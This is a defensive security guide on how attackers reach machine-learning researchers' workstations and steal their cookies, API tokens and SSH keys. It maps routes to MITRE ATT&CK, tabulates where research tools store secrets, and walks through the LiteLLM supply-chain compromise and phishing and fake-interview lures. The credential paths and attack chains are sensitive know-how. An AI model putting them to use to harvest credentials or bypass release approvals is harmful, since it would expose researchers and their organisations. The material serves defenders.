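# Initial access and credential theft through machine-learning researchers' workstations and tools

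## What a research workstation connects to and how an intrusion begins there

A research workstation is the laptop or desktop on which a machine-learning researcher writes and launches experiments. It usually runs Linux or macOS, and the researcher often has administrator rights because GPU drivers, compilers and experimental libraries are hard to install without them. The most valuable assets are model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), datasets and source code, which are mostly stored elsewhere, on clusters, in cloud storage and on code hosts. The workstation is a convenient place to begin an intrusion because it holds the credentials for all of those places and every day runs code that strangers wrote, including packages, notebooks, editor extensions and downloaded models.

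An intruder who gets code running on a research workstation has initial access. The intruder often steals credentials within minutes and may then no longer need the machine.

### Passwords, bearer credentials and key pairs

A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity. The most familiar kind is a password, which the server checks against a scrambled copy. Because passwords leak, many organisations use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof, such as a code from a phone or a touch on a security key.

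After a user signs in, the website generates a long random string, records which user it belongs to, and sends it to the browser as a session cookie. The browser attaches the cookie to each later request, and the server looks it up so the user doesn't have to sign in again. An API token does the same job for programs. The researcher creates it once on a website and pastes it into a tool, which sends it with every request. Many tokens last for months, and some never expire.

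Cookies and API tokens are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them. The server compares the string with its records and usually checks nothing else. A thief with a cookie therefore skips the sign-in page and any second factor required there, which a thief with only a password would still have to get through. The US non-profit MITRE describes the procedure in *Use Alternate Authentication Material*, an entry in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attacker behaviour. The attacker loads the cookie into their own browser and uses the site as the victim. Some forms of multi-factor authentication do not help, "since the session is already authenticated". According to MITRE's *Steal Web Session Cookie* (2019), cookies often stay valid for a long time even when nobody is using the application, and attackers can take them from the disk, the browser's memory or network traffic.

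SSH, the standard way to open a command line on a remote machine, usually works with a pair of keys. The private key stays on the laptop, and the public key goes into a file called `authorized_keys` in the user's account on the remote machine. When the laptop connects, it signs data unique to that connection with the private key, and the remote machine checks the signature with the public key. The private key never crosses the network, so someone listening in learns nothing reusable, which is an advantage over a token. That advantage is lost if malware copies a private key file that has no passphrase, because the copy works as well as the original. A passphrase helps, but MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) entry on private keys lists two ways around it: recording the keystrokes, or guessing offline for as long as the attacker likes.

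### One researcher's day

Suppose a researcher is fine-tuning a language model. She unlocks her laptop with a password, which gives her access to the disk, the operating system's password store and every file her tools left behind the day before. She then opens a browser and signs in to her employer's identity provider, the service that confirms her identity to other websites, with a password and a second factor. The resulting cookie gives access to her mail and chat and, through single sign-on, to many of the services she will use later.

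The researcher's editor, such as VS Code or Cursor, holds a token for the code host, and the coding agent inside it has an API key that can be used to run up charges with a model provider. The extensions the researcher has installed need no credential, since they already run inside the editor. Datadog Security Labs' *open source software* page of January 2026 describes the security model of both editors as based on trust, because they grant privileges to extensions and project folders on the assumption that the user chose well. Datadog was introducing its own protective tool at the time, but the description is fair.

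A researcher starts a notebook server, a program such as Jupyter that runs code typed into a browser. Jupyter normally restricts access with a random token in the web address. Anyone who has the token and can reach the server can run code with the rights of the account running the server. On a laptop, the server ordinarily accepts connections only from the laptop itself, but on a shared machine a careless setting can open it to the whole network or the internet.

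The researcher installs the library her experiment needs from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Downloading it requires no credential, but she has to trust the package, because its code runs on her machine with her permissions. If she maintains a package herself, she also has a publishing token, and anyone who has that token can release a new version to all of the package's users.

The researcher uses a token to download the base model from a model hub such as Hugging Face. Anyone who has the token can download the private models the researcher can access if it has read permission, and replace them if it has write permission. When training begins, the training script logs to an experiment tracker such as Weights & Biases using another API key. That key gives access to the settings and results of past runs, and sometimes to saved checkpoints of the model, so a competitor could use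 it to learn what the group has tried and what worked.

She pushes her changes to the code host with an SSH key or a token. Either one gives access to the private repositories, and if it has write access, it may also give access to the automated build jobs, which have their own secrets. In the afternoon she checks the cloud console. The browser authenticates with a session cookie, and the command-line tool uses separate credentials stored on disk. These give access to storage buckets of data and checkpoints, and may allow her to rent GPUs at her employer's expense. She then connects to the GPU cluster over SSH and submits a long job. Her key gives her an account on the login node, a place in the queue, and access to a shared file system where colleagues have often left their own files readable.

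By evening the researcher has typed a password twice. She got into everything else with a cookie, a token or a key file. Stolen cookies alone may give an attacker access to AI agents, service consoles and model management dashboards, according to the *Steal Web Session Cookie* entry (AML.T0113) in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

### Who wants these machines

Both criminals and states attack researchers' workstations, and they want different things. Model weights are the most expensive thing a researcher can reach, which is why RAND, a US research institute, has written security recommendations around them. Unpublished code is valuable to the same thieves. Computing power is easier to turn into money. In the ShadowRay campaign, which appears in MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018), attackers broke into exposed servers running Ray, a program that spreads machine-learning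 jobs over many machines, and stole computing power from them. Other attackers want a way to reach more victims. Mini Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program of 2026, used its victims' code repositories to publish malicious versions of packages to further victims, according to MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise*. The same entry names TeamPCP, a criminal group that has attacked open-source developer tools, and APT38, a North Korean state group that put malicious dependencies into the JavaScript packages Axios and Mastra. Attackers can also use credentials that someone else stole. MITRE's *Gather Victim Identity Information* records that they can buy them from dark-web markets and from Telegram channels that distribute the hauls of infostealers, malware built to copy saved passwords, cookies, tokens and key files. A researcher who doesn't interest any spy may therefore still lose a cluster key to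 a thief who collects every credential available, and that thief may sell it to a more selective buyer.

### The kill chain and the three tactics

In 2011 Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin, analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin, described an intrusion as a sequence of seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. They called it a kill chain, a term borrowed from the military. The intruder has to complete every stage, so the defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them.

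An attack using a malicious Python package can follow all seven stages of the intrusion kill chain. The attacker chooses a popular package and finds a way to publish under its name (reconnaissance), then hides a credential stealer in a new version (weaponisation). The package index distributes that version (delivery). When the researcher installs it, the hidden code runs (exploitation), writes a file that will start it again later (installation), contacts the attacker's server (command and control) and sends off the stolen tokens (actions on objectives).

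An intrusion that uses a stolen cookie fits the chain much less well. Someone who buys a cookie and opens the victim's cloud console hasn't delivered or installed anything there. The cloud provider can observe only the final stage, which looks like an ordinary session. Someone else carried out the earlier stages on the laptop, perhaps weeks before. If nobody was monitoring the laptop, the defender has already missed the best chances to break the chain.

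MITRE's ATT&CK framework sorts behaviour into tactics, which are the attacker's goals, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. An attacker may pursue the goals in any order and skip some. Three tactics cover most of what happens on a research workstation. Initial Access is getting in, and MITRE includes here both targeted phishing and attacks on weaknesses in public-facing servers. Credential Access is stealing the means of signing in. Persistence is staying in, which MITRE defines as keeping access "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". Because an intruder's access can survive changed credentials, a victim who changes every password but does nothing else may not have removed the intruder.

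The table follows ATT&CK v20, the current version, released on 13 October 2026. The Enterprise part of v20, which covers ordinary computers and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists new and revised Enterprise techniques but no revoked or deprecated ones, so v19 technique numbers are still valid. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April records that v19 split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, so incident reports written before then use a heading that no longer exists.

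| Route | Tactic | Technique | A control that MITRE lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing message | Initial Access | T1566 | Email authentication, user training |
| Exposed notebook server | Initial Access | T1190 | Restrict network access to internal services |
| Malicious package | Initial Access | T1195.001 | Internal repositories of approved packages |
| Editor extension | Persistence | T1176.002 | Extension allow list |
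| Token in a readable file | Credential Access | T1552.001 | Search for such files and reduce the exposure |
| Stolen session cookie | Credential Access | T1539 | FIDO security keys, trusted-device rules, shorter cookie life |
| Stolen SSH private key | Credential Access | T1552.004 | Separate cryptographic hardware, strong passphrases |
| Added SSH public key | Persistence | T1098.004 | Restrict access to `authorized_keys` |
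| Python startup hook | Persistence | T1546.018 | No easy preventive control |

T1190 covers a notebook server open to the internet without a password, because MITRE counts misconfigurations as well as software bugs as weaknesses. SSH keys take two rows because an attacker can misuse them in two ways. The attacker can copy the researcher's private key and sign in as her, or add a public key of their own to her account on the cluster, as MITRE's *Account Manipulation* (2020) describes. The added key keeps working after she replaces hers. Editor extensions come under Persistence because a malicious extension runs every time the editor starts, as MITRE's *Software Extensions* (2025) explains. An extension can also give an attacker initial access, and when it arrives through a marketplace, MITRE refers the reader to T1195.001.

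Real intrusions combine several of the techniques in the table. MITRE lists TeamPCP or its malware under six of the nine. The group compromised packages and editor extensions, and it exploited misconfigured build jobs, which MITRE classifies as T1190. Its credential stealer checks more than 50 file paths, according to MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) entry on credentials in files. The stealer also searches for SSH keys and leaves a Python startup hook behind. Blocking only one of these techniques would have hindered TeamPCP but not necessarily stopped it.

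### From a row to a control

Defenders can use each row to identify what the attacker depends on at that point and remove it. In the malicious package route, which attackers used to compromise two OpenAI employees' devices, the attacker depends on a workstation that fetches whatever the public index offers. MITRE suggests that developers pull from internal repositories of verified packages and lock dependencies to specific versions instead of taking the latest. Locking keeps out later malicious releases, but it doesn't help if the locked version is already malicious.

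MITRE also describes a pattern to watch for, in which a package manager writes new files, the files immediately run and start a shell, and the machine then connects to an unfamiliar address. Many legitimate installations on a research workstation also fit this pattern, because machine-learning packages compile code and download large files from many sources. Restricting where packages come from therefore matters more on a research workstation than on an accountant's laptop.

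The cookie row needs more than one control because an attacker can get the cookie in more than one way. A phishing site that relays the real sign-in page can capture the cookie when the real site issues it. A FIDO security key prevents this because it works only with the domain it was registered for. It doesn't stop malware from copying the cookie from the disk after a genuine sign-in. For that case, MITRE recommends accepting sign-ins only from trusted devices, so that the cookie is useless on the attacker's machine, and making cookies expire sooner, so that the attacker has to return and risk detection again. The device restriction doesn't stop an intruder who works from the researcher's own laptop.

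Python processes certain files, known as startup hooks, whenever it starts. These include path configuration files ending in `.pth`, and Python automatically runs any line in them that begins with `import`. A researcher may start Python dozens of times a day. MITRE's *Event Triggered Execution* (2025) states that preventive controls cannot easily mitigate abuse of these hooks because they are a normal feature of the language. It suggests detecting the technique by looking for changes to the hook files and linking them to Python processes that nobody started or to unexpected outbound connections. Legitimate packages also install `.pth` files, so an alert about a new one is of little use unless the defender knows which ones belong on the machine.

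## Listing and reducing the credentials that research tools store

Malware that runs under a researcher's account can read every file the researcher can. Many research tools save credentials in such files, often unencrypted, so that the researcher doesn't have to sign in before each command. The defender therefore needs a list of the credentials on the machine that shows what each one gives access to and how long it stays valid. The defender can then delete some of them and limit the rest before anyone steals them.

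### Where the tools keep their secrets

The files that real malware has collected are a good place to start. In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that sends requests to many model providers through one interface. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) lists 31 files and folders that the credential stealer took. They include settings for cloud tools, Kubernetes and Docker; saved git and database passwords; and six kinds of command history. The table covers most of those that matter to a researcher and adds notebooks, `.env` files and coding agents. Default locations vary with the version and the operating system, so a tool may keep its secret elsewhere.

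| Tool | Where to look | Usual scope | Usual lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud command-line tools | `~/.aws`, `~/.azure`, `~/.config/gcloud` | Storage, GPU rental and anything else the account's role allows | Static keys last until someone deletes them; sign-in sessions last hours but often renew |
| Hugging Face | `~/.cache/huggingface`, the `HF_TOKEN` variable | Private models and datasets, to read or also to replace | A browser sign-in renews while in use; a pasted token usually lasts until someone revokes it |
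| Experiment tracker, such as Weights & Biases | `~/.netrc` | Every project the researcher can open | Usually until someone revokes it |
| Kubernetes, which schedules jobs on many clusters | `~/.kube/config` | Jobs, and often the secrets other jobs use | From minutes to a year or more, depending on the cluster |
| git and the GitHub command-line tool | `~/.git-credentials`, `~/.config/gh` | Often every repository the researcher can reach | Months, or no fixed end |
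| Project settings | `.env` files in project folders | Whatever services the project calls | That of the key inside |
| Shell history | `~/.bash_history`, `~/.zsh_history` | Any key the researcher typed into a command | That of the key inside |
| Notebooks | Saved outputs in `.ipynb` files | Any key that a cell printed | That of the key inside |
| Coding agents | The agent's settings folder, `mcp.json` | The model provider's account and every connected tool | Mixed; API keys usually last until someone revokes them |

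Hugging Face has improved the default for its login command. According to the *Hub Python Library documentation*, the command now opens a browser sign-in and saves a token that expires, though the tool refreshes it automatically while the researcher keeps using it. The researcher can still paste in a token made on the website, and many older scripts depend on one. A guide from the University of Virginia shows that the libraries read tokens from environment variables as well as from the saved login file. A defender who deletes only the saved file may leave a working copy of the token in a shell start-up script or a notebook.

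Keys in notebooks are easy to overlook because the file stores each cell's output with its code. If a cell once printed a configuration that contained a key, the key can stay in the file after the researcher deletes the print statement. A newer place to look is the configuration files of coding agents. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and the configuration file for those connections often contains a key for each tool. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) points out that popular setup guides show users how to put the keys there.

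### Making the list

The defender, ideally sitting with the researcher, first checks the places in the table and then runs a secret scanner over the home directory, including notebooks and history files. A secret scanner is a program that searches text for strings that look like credentials. The defender also checks the current session's environment variables separately, because they may not appear in any file. The list should contain each credential's name and perhaps its last four characters, but never the whole value, because an attacker who found the list would then have every credential in one place.

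The next step is to open each service's settings page and compare its active tokens with those on the laptop. This finds tokens that the researcher created for an old machine or a finished project. Administrators of a Hugging Face organisation can do part of this work centrally. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a listing that shows the permissions of fine-grained tokens and helps identify unused ones. Some scanners can help too. GitGuardian's *Hugging Face user access token* page describes a detector that can check whether a token still works, list its permissions and revoke it.

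Each entry should record the owner, the systems the credential opens, whether it can write, when it expires, every known copy, and how to revoke it. One machine often holds several copies of the same credential. In late 2025 a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud 2 infected JavaScript packages and stole data from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian rescanned the stolen data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, editor settings and tool caches. About 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 5% held over 100.

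These numbers are at best a rough guide to research laptops. GitGuardian notes that 59% of the machines were runners for automated build jobs, not personal workstations. The malware also didn't search the memory folders of coding agents, so the counts may be too low.

Hosting platforms, managed databases and model gateways outside the organisation also store copies of their customers' keys. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) counts six such suppliers that told customers about leaked secrets between 14 and 21 October 2026. If a researcher has pasted a cloud key into a demo-hosting site, the inventory should include that site.

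### How often AI credentials leak

GitGuardian, a security company that scans new public commits on GitHub, counted 28.65 million new secrets there in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 belonged to AI services, an increase of 81%. Leaks of Weights & Biases keys rose by 114%, while leaks of Hugging Face tokens stayed level. MCP configuration files contained 24,008 different secrets, and 2,117 of them worked when GitGuardian tested them.

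GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, added 105 detectors during the year, many for AI services. Part of the 81% rise comes from these detectors, which recognise some AI providers' keys that earlier versions would have labelled generic. The number of public commits also rose by 43%, faster than the number of secrets, so the average commit was slightly less likely to leak one. GitGuardian found more leaks in commits written with the coding agent Claude Code, which reached 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August 2025, but by December the rate had fallen to 13, about the same as for people working without it.

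GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. In 2025, 28% of incidents occurred entirely outside code, in chat, ticket and document tools, where people paste keys while trying to fix urgent problems.

Wiz's *Exposure Report*, from November 2025, covers fewer organisations but in more depth. Wiz, a cloud security company, searched the commit histories, deleted forks, job logs and code snippets of the private companies in the Forbes AI 50, leaving out the few with no presence on GitHub. It also identified employees and contributors and searched their personal repositories, using detectors for AI keys that ordinary scanners often miss. It found verified leaks at 65% of the companies, including one with no public repositories and only 14 organisation members. The individual cases are more informative than the percentage,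 which counts a company that leaked one minor key the same as one that exposed everything. At one unnamed company, a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models, and employees' Weights & Biases keys exposed the training data for many private models. Wiz found LangChain's keys in Python files, notebooks and `.env` files, all of which are on the researcher's side of the inventory.

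Many leaked keys keep working for years. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and over 64% were still valid. GitGuardian says this is because teams have copied the same credential into build systems, container images and several repositories, and are afraid that changing it will break something. Reporting a leak doesn't always help. Almost half of Wiz's disclosures reached nobody or got no reply.

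### From a leaked key to a malicious release

One unrevoked key led to the LiteLLM attack of October 2026, even though the project had tightened its release process after the March attack. Willison wrote that the thieves in March had probably obtained LiteLLM's PyPI credentials through a security scanner that its build jobs used. The project responded by moving testing and release into separate repositories and adopting Trusted Publishing. Under this system, PyPI checks the build job's identity and gives it a short-lived credential, so nobody has to store a publishing token.

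*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack back to 27 May, when someone committed a configuration file to one of the company's public repositories. The file contained the master key to an internal deployment of LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents. The team noticed quickly and force-pushed over the commit, which replaces the visible history with a version that lacks it. But a force push doesn't remove copies that other people have already downloaded, and GitHub may still show the old commit to anyone who has its identifier. The team also identified the key as one to revoke, but nobody revoked it, and it worked for another 136 days.

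On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform. The platform's agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes, and someone had given them the GitHub organisation owner's personal command-line token, with no restriction on its scope. The attacker extracted that token and could then control every repository. GitHub treats such a token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so its usual confirmation step for sensitive changes didn't apply.

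According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker began adding throwaway branches to two repositories at 22:11 UTC that evening to collect more credentials. Automated jobs on those branches sent the attacker the secrets they could access, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker deleted the job records a few minutes later. The attacker also stole tokens for several other internal systems in the same way, and searched those systems mainly for keys to model providers.

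On 21 October the attacker tried to make the release process fetch its code from a lookalike repository whose owner's name differed by one hyphen. The approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. A release also normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule to release more often, and any two engineers could now start and approve a release. The attacker started it with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang add that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though this would have been more noticeable in the logs.

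Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. The infected container images stayed available until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads, though one machine can download a package many times. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the release by 26 October, but the thieves were trying stolen cloud keys within hours.

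Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the malware ran from a startup hook. It collected nearly everything in the inventory above. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, lists cloud and Kubernetes credentials, tokens of AI developer tools, browser passwords, environment variables and the provider keys in the gateway's own database. On rented cloud machines, the malware also requested the temporary credentials that the cloud provider issues to the machine, so it could steal credentials even from a machine with no key on its disk.

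Revoking the master key in May would have closed this route completely. A token limited to the few repositories the agents worked on would have left the attacker inside the platform but without control of the organisation. Trusted Publishing did not help because the attacker never needed a publishing token. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own release pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, so checking the signature would not have warned users.

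In response, LiteLLM removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and revoked all its tokens, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had reached. Other companies have also missed a key when replacing credentials. The hosting platform Zeabur changed its credentials after a breach in August 2026 but overlooked administrator tokens from January 2024 that had no expiry date. In October, as Heaton recounts, an attacker used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million records of customers' environment variables.

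After a leak, the team should therefore issue a replacement key, revoke the old one and only then clean up the repository. If the key gives access to anything important, they should revoke it without waiting for the replacement, even though some jobs will fail. Someone should then try the old key to confirm that the service rejects it. That test takes a minute and would have exposed LiteLLM's mistake in May.

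### What each remedy leaves open

An operating-system keychain, such as the one in macOS or GNOME Keyring on Linux, encrypts stored secrets and unlocks them when the user signs in. It protects against a stolen disk, a copied backup and malware that only collects known files. It protects much less against malware running as the user while the keychain is unlocked. On a typical Linux desktop, any program in the user's session can request the secrets. macOS can prompt the user before giving an item to an unfamiliar program, but malware can often get the secret by running the tool that stored it, since many command-line tools will print their own token. Remote Linux machines often have no keychain running, so some tools store their secrets there in a plaintext file.

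Narrowly scoped tokens limit what a thief can access. Hugging Face offers fine-grained tokens and recommends a separate one for each use, so that revoking one doesn't break the others. But by default, organisations on Hugging Face also accept tokens with general read or write access, and an administrator on a paid plan has to change the policy to refuse them. Even a narrow token must grant the access a researcher's work requires. If she fine-tunes an unreleased model, her token must be able to read it, so a thief who steals the token can download the model too.

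Short-lived tokens help when a thief is slow to use them or sells them to someone else, but not when the thief uses them at once or can also steal whatever renews them. For example, Hugging Face's storage system uses file-transfer tokens that are limited in time and scope, but a program obtains them by presenting the longer-lived Hub token, according to Hugging Face's *Xet documentation*. A thief who can read the Hub token from a file can therefore obtain as many transfer tokens as needed.

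Brokered identity removes the stored key. The researcher or the job proves its identity to a trusted service, the broker, which issues a temporary credential for the task. Trusted Publishing and company sign-in for cloud tools both work this way. The broker can record each request and refuse new ones as soon as someone reports a theft. But it issues credentials to whoever controls the session or the job, as it did at LiteLLM. I would still put brokered identity first for cloud and cluster access, because it leaves far less to find on the disk.

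Secret scanning finds keys that are already in the wrong place. A scan before each commit can stop a researcher from publishing a key, and a scan of old notebooks can find keys she has forgotten. Scanning doesn't stop malware from reading a key stored in its proper place. Scanners also miss new key formats, and GitGuardian estimates that teams that pursue only the secrets a tool can confirm as working overlook 46% of the critical ones. The LiteLLM team found the leaked key quickly, and the failure happened after that.

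### Ranking one laptop's credentials

Multiplying the number of systems a credential opens by the number of days it will stay valid gives a score that helps defenders decide what to change first. A system means anything the defender would have to investigate separately after a theft, such as a storage service or a code host. A credential with no expiry date counts as valid for 365 days. The table applies the score to an invented but ordinary laptop with nine credentials, leaving out SSH keys.

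| Credential | Before | Score | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static cloud key | 6 systems × 365 days | 2,190 | Daily sign-in, narrower role: 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Broad GitHub token | 5 × 365 | 1,825 | Two repositories only: 1 × 30 | 30 |
| Kubernetes credential | 2 × 365 | 730 | Daily sign-in: 2 × 0.5 | 1 |
| Hugging Face write token | 2 × 365 | 730 | Read-only, models only: 1 × 90 | 90 |
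| Coding agent's token for tickets and wiki | 2 × 365 | 730 | Unused, so revoked | 0 |
| Experiment tracker key | 1 × 365 | 365 | Replaced every 90 days | 90 |
| Model provider key in shell history | 1 × 365 | 365 | Replaced every 90 days, with a spending limit | 90 |
| PyPI publishing token | 1 × 365 | 365 | Revoked in favour of Trusted Publishing | 0 |
| Database password in a notebook output | 1 × 365 | 365 | Password changed, output cleared | 0 |
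| Total | | 7,665 | | 302.5 |

The total falls by 96%, and the first two changes account for more than half of the reduction. The researcher signs in once a day for the cloud and the cluster and replaces a few keys each quarter.

The score gives only a first ordering, because it doesn't include how much harm each system could suffer. It ranks the PyPI token level with the experiment tracker key, although a thief could use the PyPI token to infect everyone who installs the package. The defender should move such a credential to the top by hand, along with any that can create new credentials or delete backups. The half-day figures are correct only if the sign-in ends after half a day. If the laptop stores something that renews the cloud session for 30 days, the correct figure is 30 days.

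An intruder who remains on the laptop can also steal the new credentials at the next sign-in, so the defender has to remove the malware before replacing any keys, or replace them from a clean machine. A half-day credential would expire in the middle of a long training run, so the cluster should give each job its own identity with access to that job's data and checkpoints. Otherwise researchers will go back to using a static cloud key and copy it into the job's settings.

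## Recognising deception aimed at researchers

An attacker can avoid breaking into a research workstation by persuading its owner to run the attacker's program or send the files herself. Researchers are easier to persuade than most office workers because so much of their work begins with a message from a stranger. Students ask for the code behind a paper, journal editors send manuscripts to review, conference organisers invite talks, recruiters set coding tests, and companies offer early access to models. A researcher who ignored all of these would lose collaborators and perhaps her next job. RSOC's *When 'Hello from a Colleague' Is an Act of Espionage* (2026), published by a security centre at the University of Texas, also attributes attacks on faculty and graduate students to an academic culture that encourages open sharing.

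The false story behind such a message is called a pretext. The action the attacker requests matters more than the pretext, because that action determines what the attacker gains and which check would stop the attack.

### Requests to send code or open a document

The simplest deception is to pose as someone the researcher knows and ask for the files. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Charged for Multi-Year “Spear-Phishing” Campaign*, Song Wu, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned aerospace company, opened email accounts in the names of American researchers and engineers. He then wrote to people who knew them and asked for restricted aerospace software or its source code. Prosecutors charged him in September 2024 with 14 counts of wire fraud and 14 of aggravated identity theft. He remains at large, and no court has tested the allegations.

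NASA's Office of Inspector General began investigating when someone reported a Gmail account in the name of an established professor who often worked with NASA. Its *NASA Investigators Expose a Chinese National Phishing for Defense Software* reports dozens of targets between January 2017 and December 2021, some of whom sent the requested software. Song, the sender, made his messages less convincing by asking for the same program several times and not explaining why he needed it.

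The attacker needed no malware, so endpoint monitoring would have found nothing. Email authentication, one of the measures RSOC recommends, would have helped only a little. It confirms that a message came from the domain in the sender's address, which stops an attacker from forging a professor's university address. But an attacker can still open a Gmail account in the professor's name, and its messages will pass the check because they do come from Gmail.

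Some attackers offer to pay for sensitive information. The U.S. Department of Justice and the FBI disabled 13 websites that they linked to suspected Chinese agents seeking such information, including sites for sham consulting firms. An official warned about offers of easy income for vague "consulting" work. For a researcher, such an offer could be a paid call about how her group trains its models.

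An attacker can get onto a researcher's machine by asking them to open a document. In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint described emails sent to AI experts in American companies, universities and government. The sender claimed to have trouble with an AI tool and attached an archive that installed a remote-control program called SugarGh0st. That October OpenAI reported that a suspected Chinese group had tried the same program on its staff, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The group wrote to both work and personal addresses, but OpenAI's filters protected only the work ones.

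### Coding tests and interview repositories

Researchers often run a stranger's repository to reproduce a result, and job applicants have another reason to do so quickly. Microsoft's *Contagious Interview malware delivered through fake developer job interviews* (2026) describes a campaign, active since at least December 2022, in which attackers pose as recruiters from cryptocurrency traders and AI companies. After a technical discussion, they set an assignment that requires the applicant to download and run a repository from a well-known code host. The code installs a backdoor that lets the attackers search the machine for key files, environment files and password-manager data.

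In recent versions, the applicant can infect her laptop even if she only means to read the code. When she opens the project in VS Code, the editor prompts her to say whether she trusts its author. If she agrees, it automatically runs a task file in the project, and that file fetches the backdoor. Another version sends her to a fake interview website that displays an invented technical fault and a command to paste to fix it.

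In September 2026, authorities in Australia, Germany, Japan and the United States blamed a North Korean group for infecting more than 30,000 devices through fake coding tests. TechSpot's *Hackers use fake coding tests to infect 30,000 devices* reports proceeds of at least $10.71 million. The group mainly targeted software engineers, web designers and cryptocurrency workers, so the total doesn't show how many machine-learning researchers it reached. Similar campaigns have targeted groups closer to these researchers. Munene, in *Fake Recruiters Linked to North Korea Hit 3,100 IPs*, cites a count of 3,136 targeted internet addresses at AI, cryptocurrency and finance firms. SC Media's *Suspected North Korean actors use fake coding assignments to steal crypto* lists education among the main sectors targeted in a campaign of more than 250 emails in April and May 2026.

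Applicants have become more suspicious. Reuters' *How North Korean hackers are using fake job offers to steal cryptocurrency* (2025) found that people in the cryptocurrency industry now routinely screen recruiters. The attackers have responded by borrowing the credibility of real people and places:

- In July 2026 Elastic Security Labs, the research group of a software company, described a fake job and coding challenge that attackers had posted in the company's own community Slack.
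- Indicator's *I got inside a North Korean hiring scam* describes an operation that recruited freelancers who didn't know whom they were working for. A friendly video call with a real person therefore proves little.
- Attackers have also planted malware in their victims' repositories, so that it spreads to anyone who clones them, according to VPNCentral's *Void Dokkaebi uses fake job interviews to spread malware through code repositories*. A dangerous repository can therefore come from a colleague who is exactly who he claims to be.

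### Fake installers and account notices

When a developer releases a model, researchers want to try it the same day. On 24 April 2026, within hours of DeepSeek's preview of its V4 model, an attacker created a GitHub organisation, a repository and a download page in about 45 minutes. Microsoft reported in June that the first known victim downloaded the fake installer roughly four hours later. The installer delivered Vidar, an infostealer.

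The fake repository's page carried DeepSeek's logo and genuine benchmark results, and it had 91 stars within four days. DeepSeek had published no V4 repository on GitHub, so the fake one had little competition there, and on 28 April it was the only result for "DeepSeek-V4 installer". Bing ranked it above the official Hugging Face page in a search for the weights, and on Google the repository and two copies took three of the top four places. The attacker had also added a file to attract AI-assisted search tools, so asking a chatbot for the link might not have been safer.

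A careful reader could have noticed that the repository contained no model code, that one author had made all nine commits in quick succession, and that it named two different licences. But few people inspect a licence before downloading, and the next attacker can easily avoid these mistakes. Microsoft found the same malware under names that imitated GPT-5.5, Claude Code, Kimi and Gemma.

The DeepSeek installer ran only on Windows, so it could not run on most research workstations. A valid digital signature would not have proved it was safe. In a separate campaign in March, criminals distributed Vidar as an "AI plugin" signed with a fraudulently obtained Microsoft certificate, and targeted over 66,000 devices in one run.

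Attackers use fake account notices to exploit researchers' fear of losing a tool they use. Between 20 and 22 April 2026, attackers sent emails in Anthropic's name to people at more than 2,000 organisations, over half of them in information technology. The emails accused recipients of breaking Claude's usage policy and attached a PDF appeal form. A link in the form led through a human-verification page and a reference code to a final page, which was offline by the time Microsoft investigated. Microsoft inferred from the surrounding infrastructure that this page relayed the victim's Microsoft sign-in and captured the resulting token. An appeal to Anthropic has no reason to require a Microsoft sign-in, but victims would have reached that page only after several official-looking steps.

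### Checking a request

The table gives one check for each kind of request. The times are rough estimates for someone who has done the check before.

| Request | Check | Time | How a mistake shows later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send code or data | Ask the colleague through a phone number or chat account saved before the message came | 5 minutes, or a day across time zones | The real colleague knows nothing about it |
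| Open a document | Use a viewer in the browser, and refuse archives and programs | 1 minute | The document appears, and an unfamiliar program starts behind it |
| Run a repository or coding test | Use a disposable virtual machine with no credentials | 10 minutes if one is ready, an hour if not | The editor starts a shell that downloads something, or a script reads files across the disk |
| Install a tool or model | Start at the developer's known website and follow its link | 3 minutes | A new program runs from the downloads folder, and strange sign-ins follow |
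| Sign in | Close the message and open the service from a bookmark | 1 minute | The account shows no such notice, and the sign-in log lists an unknown device |

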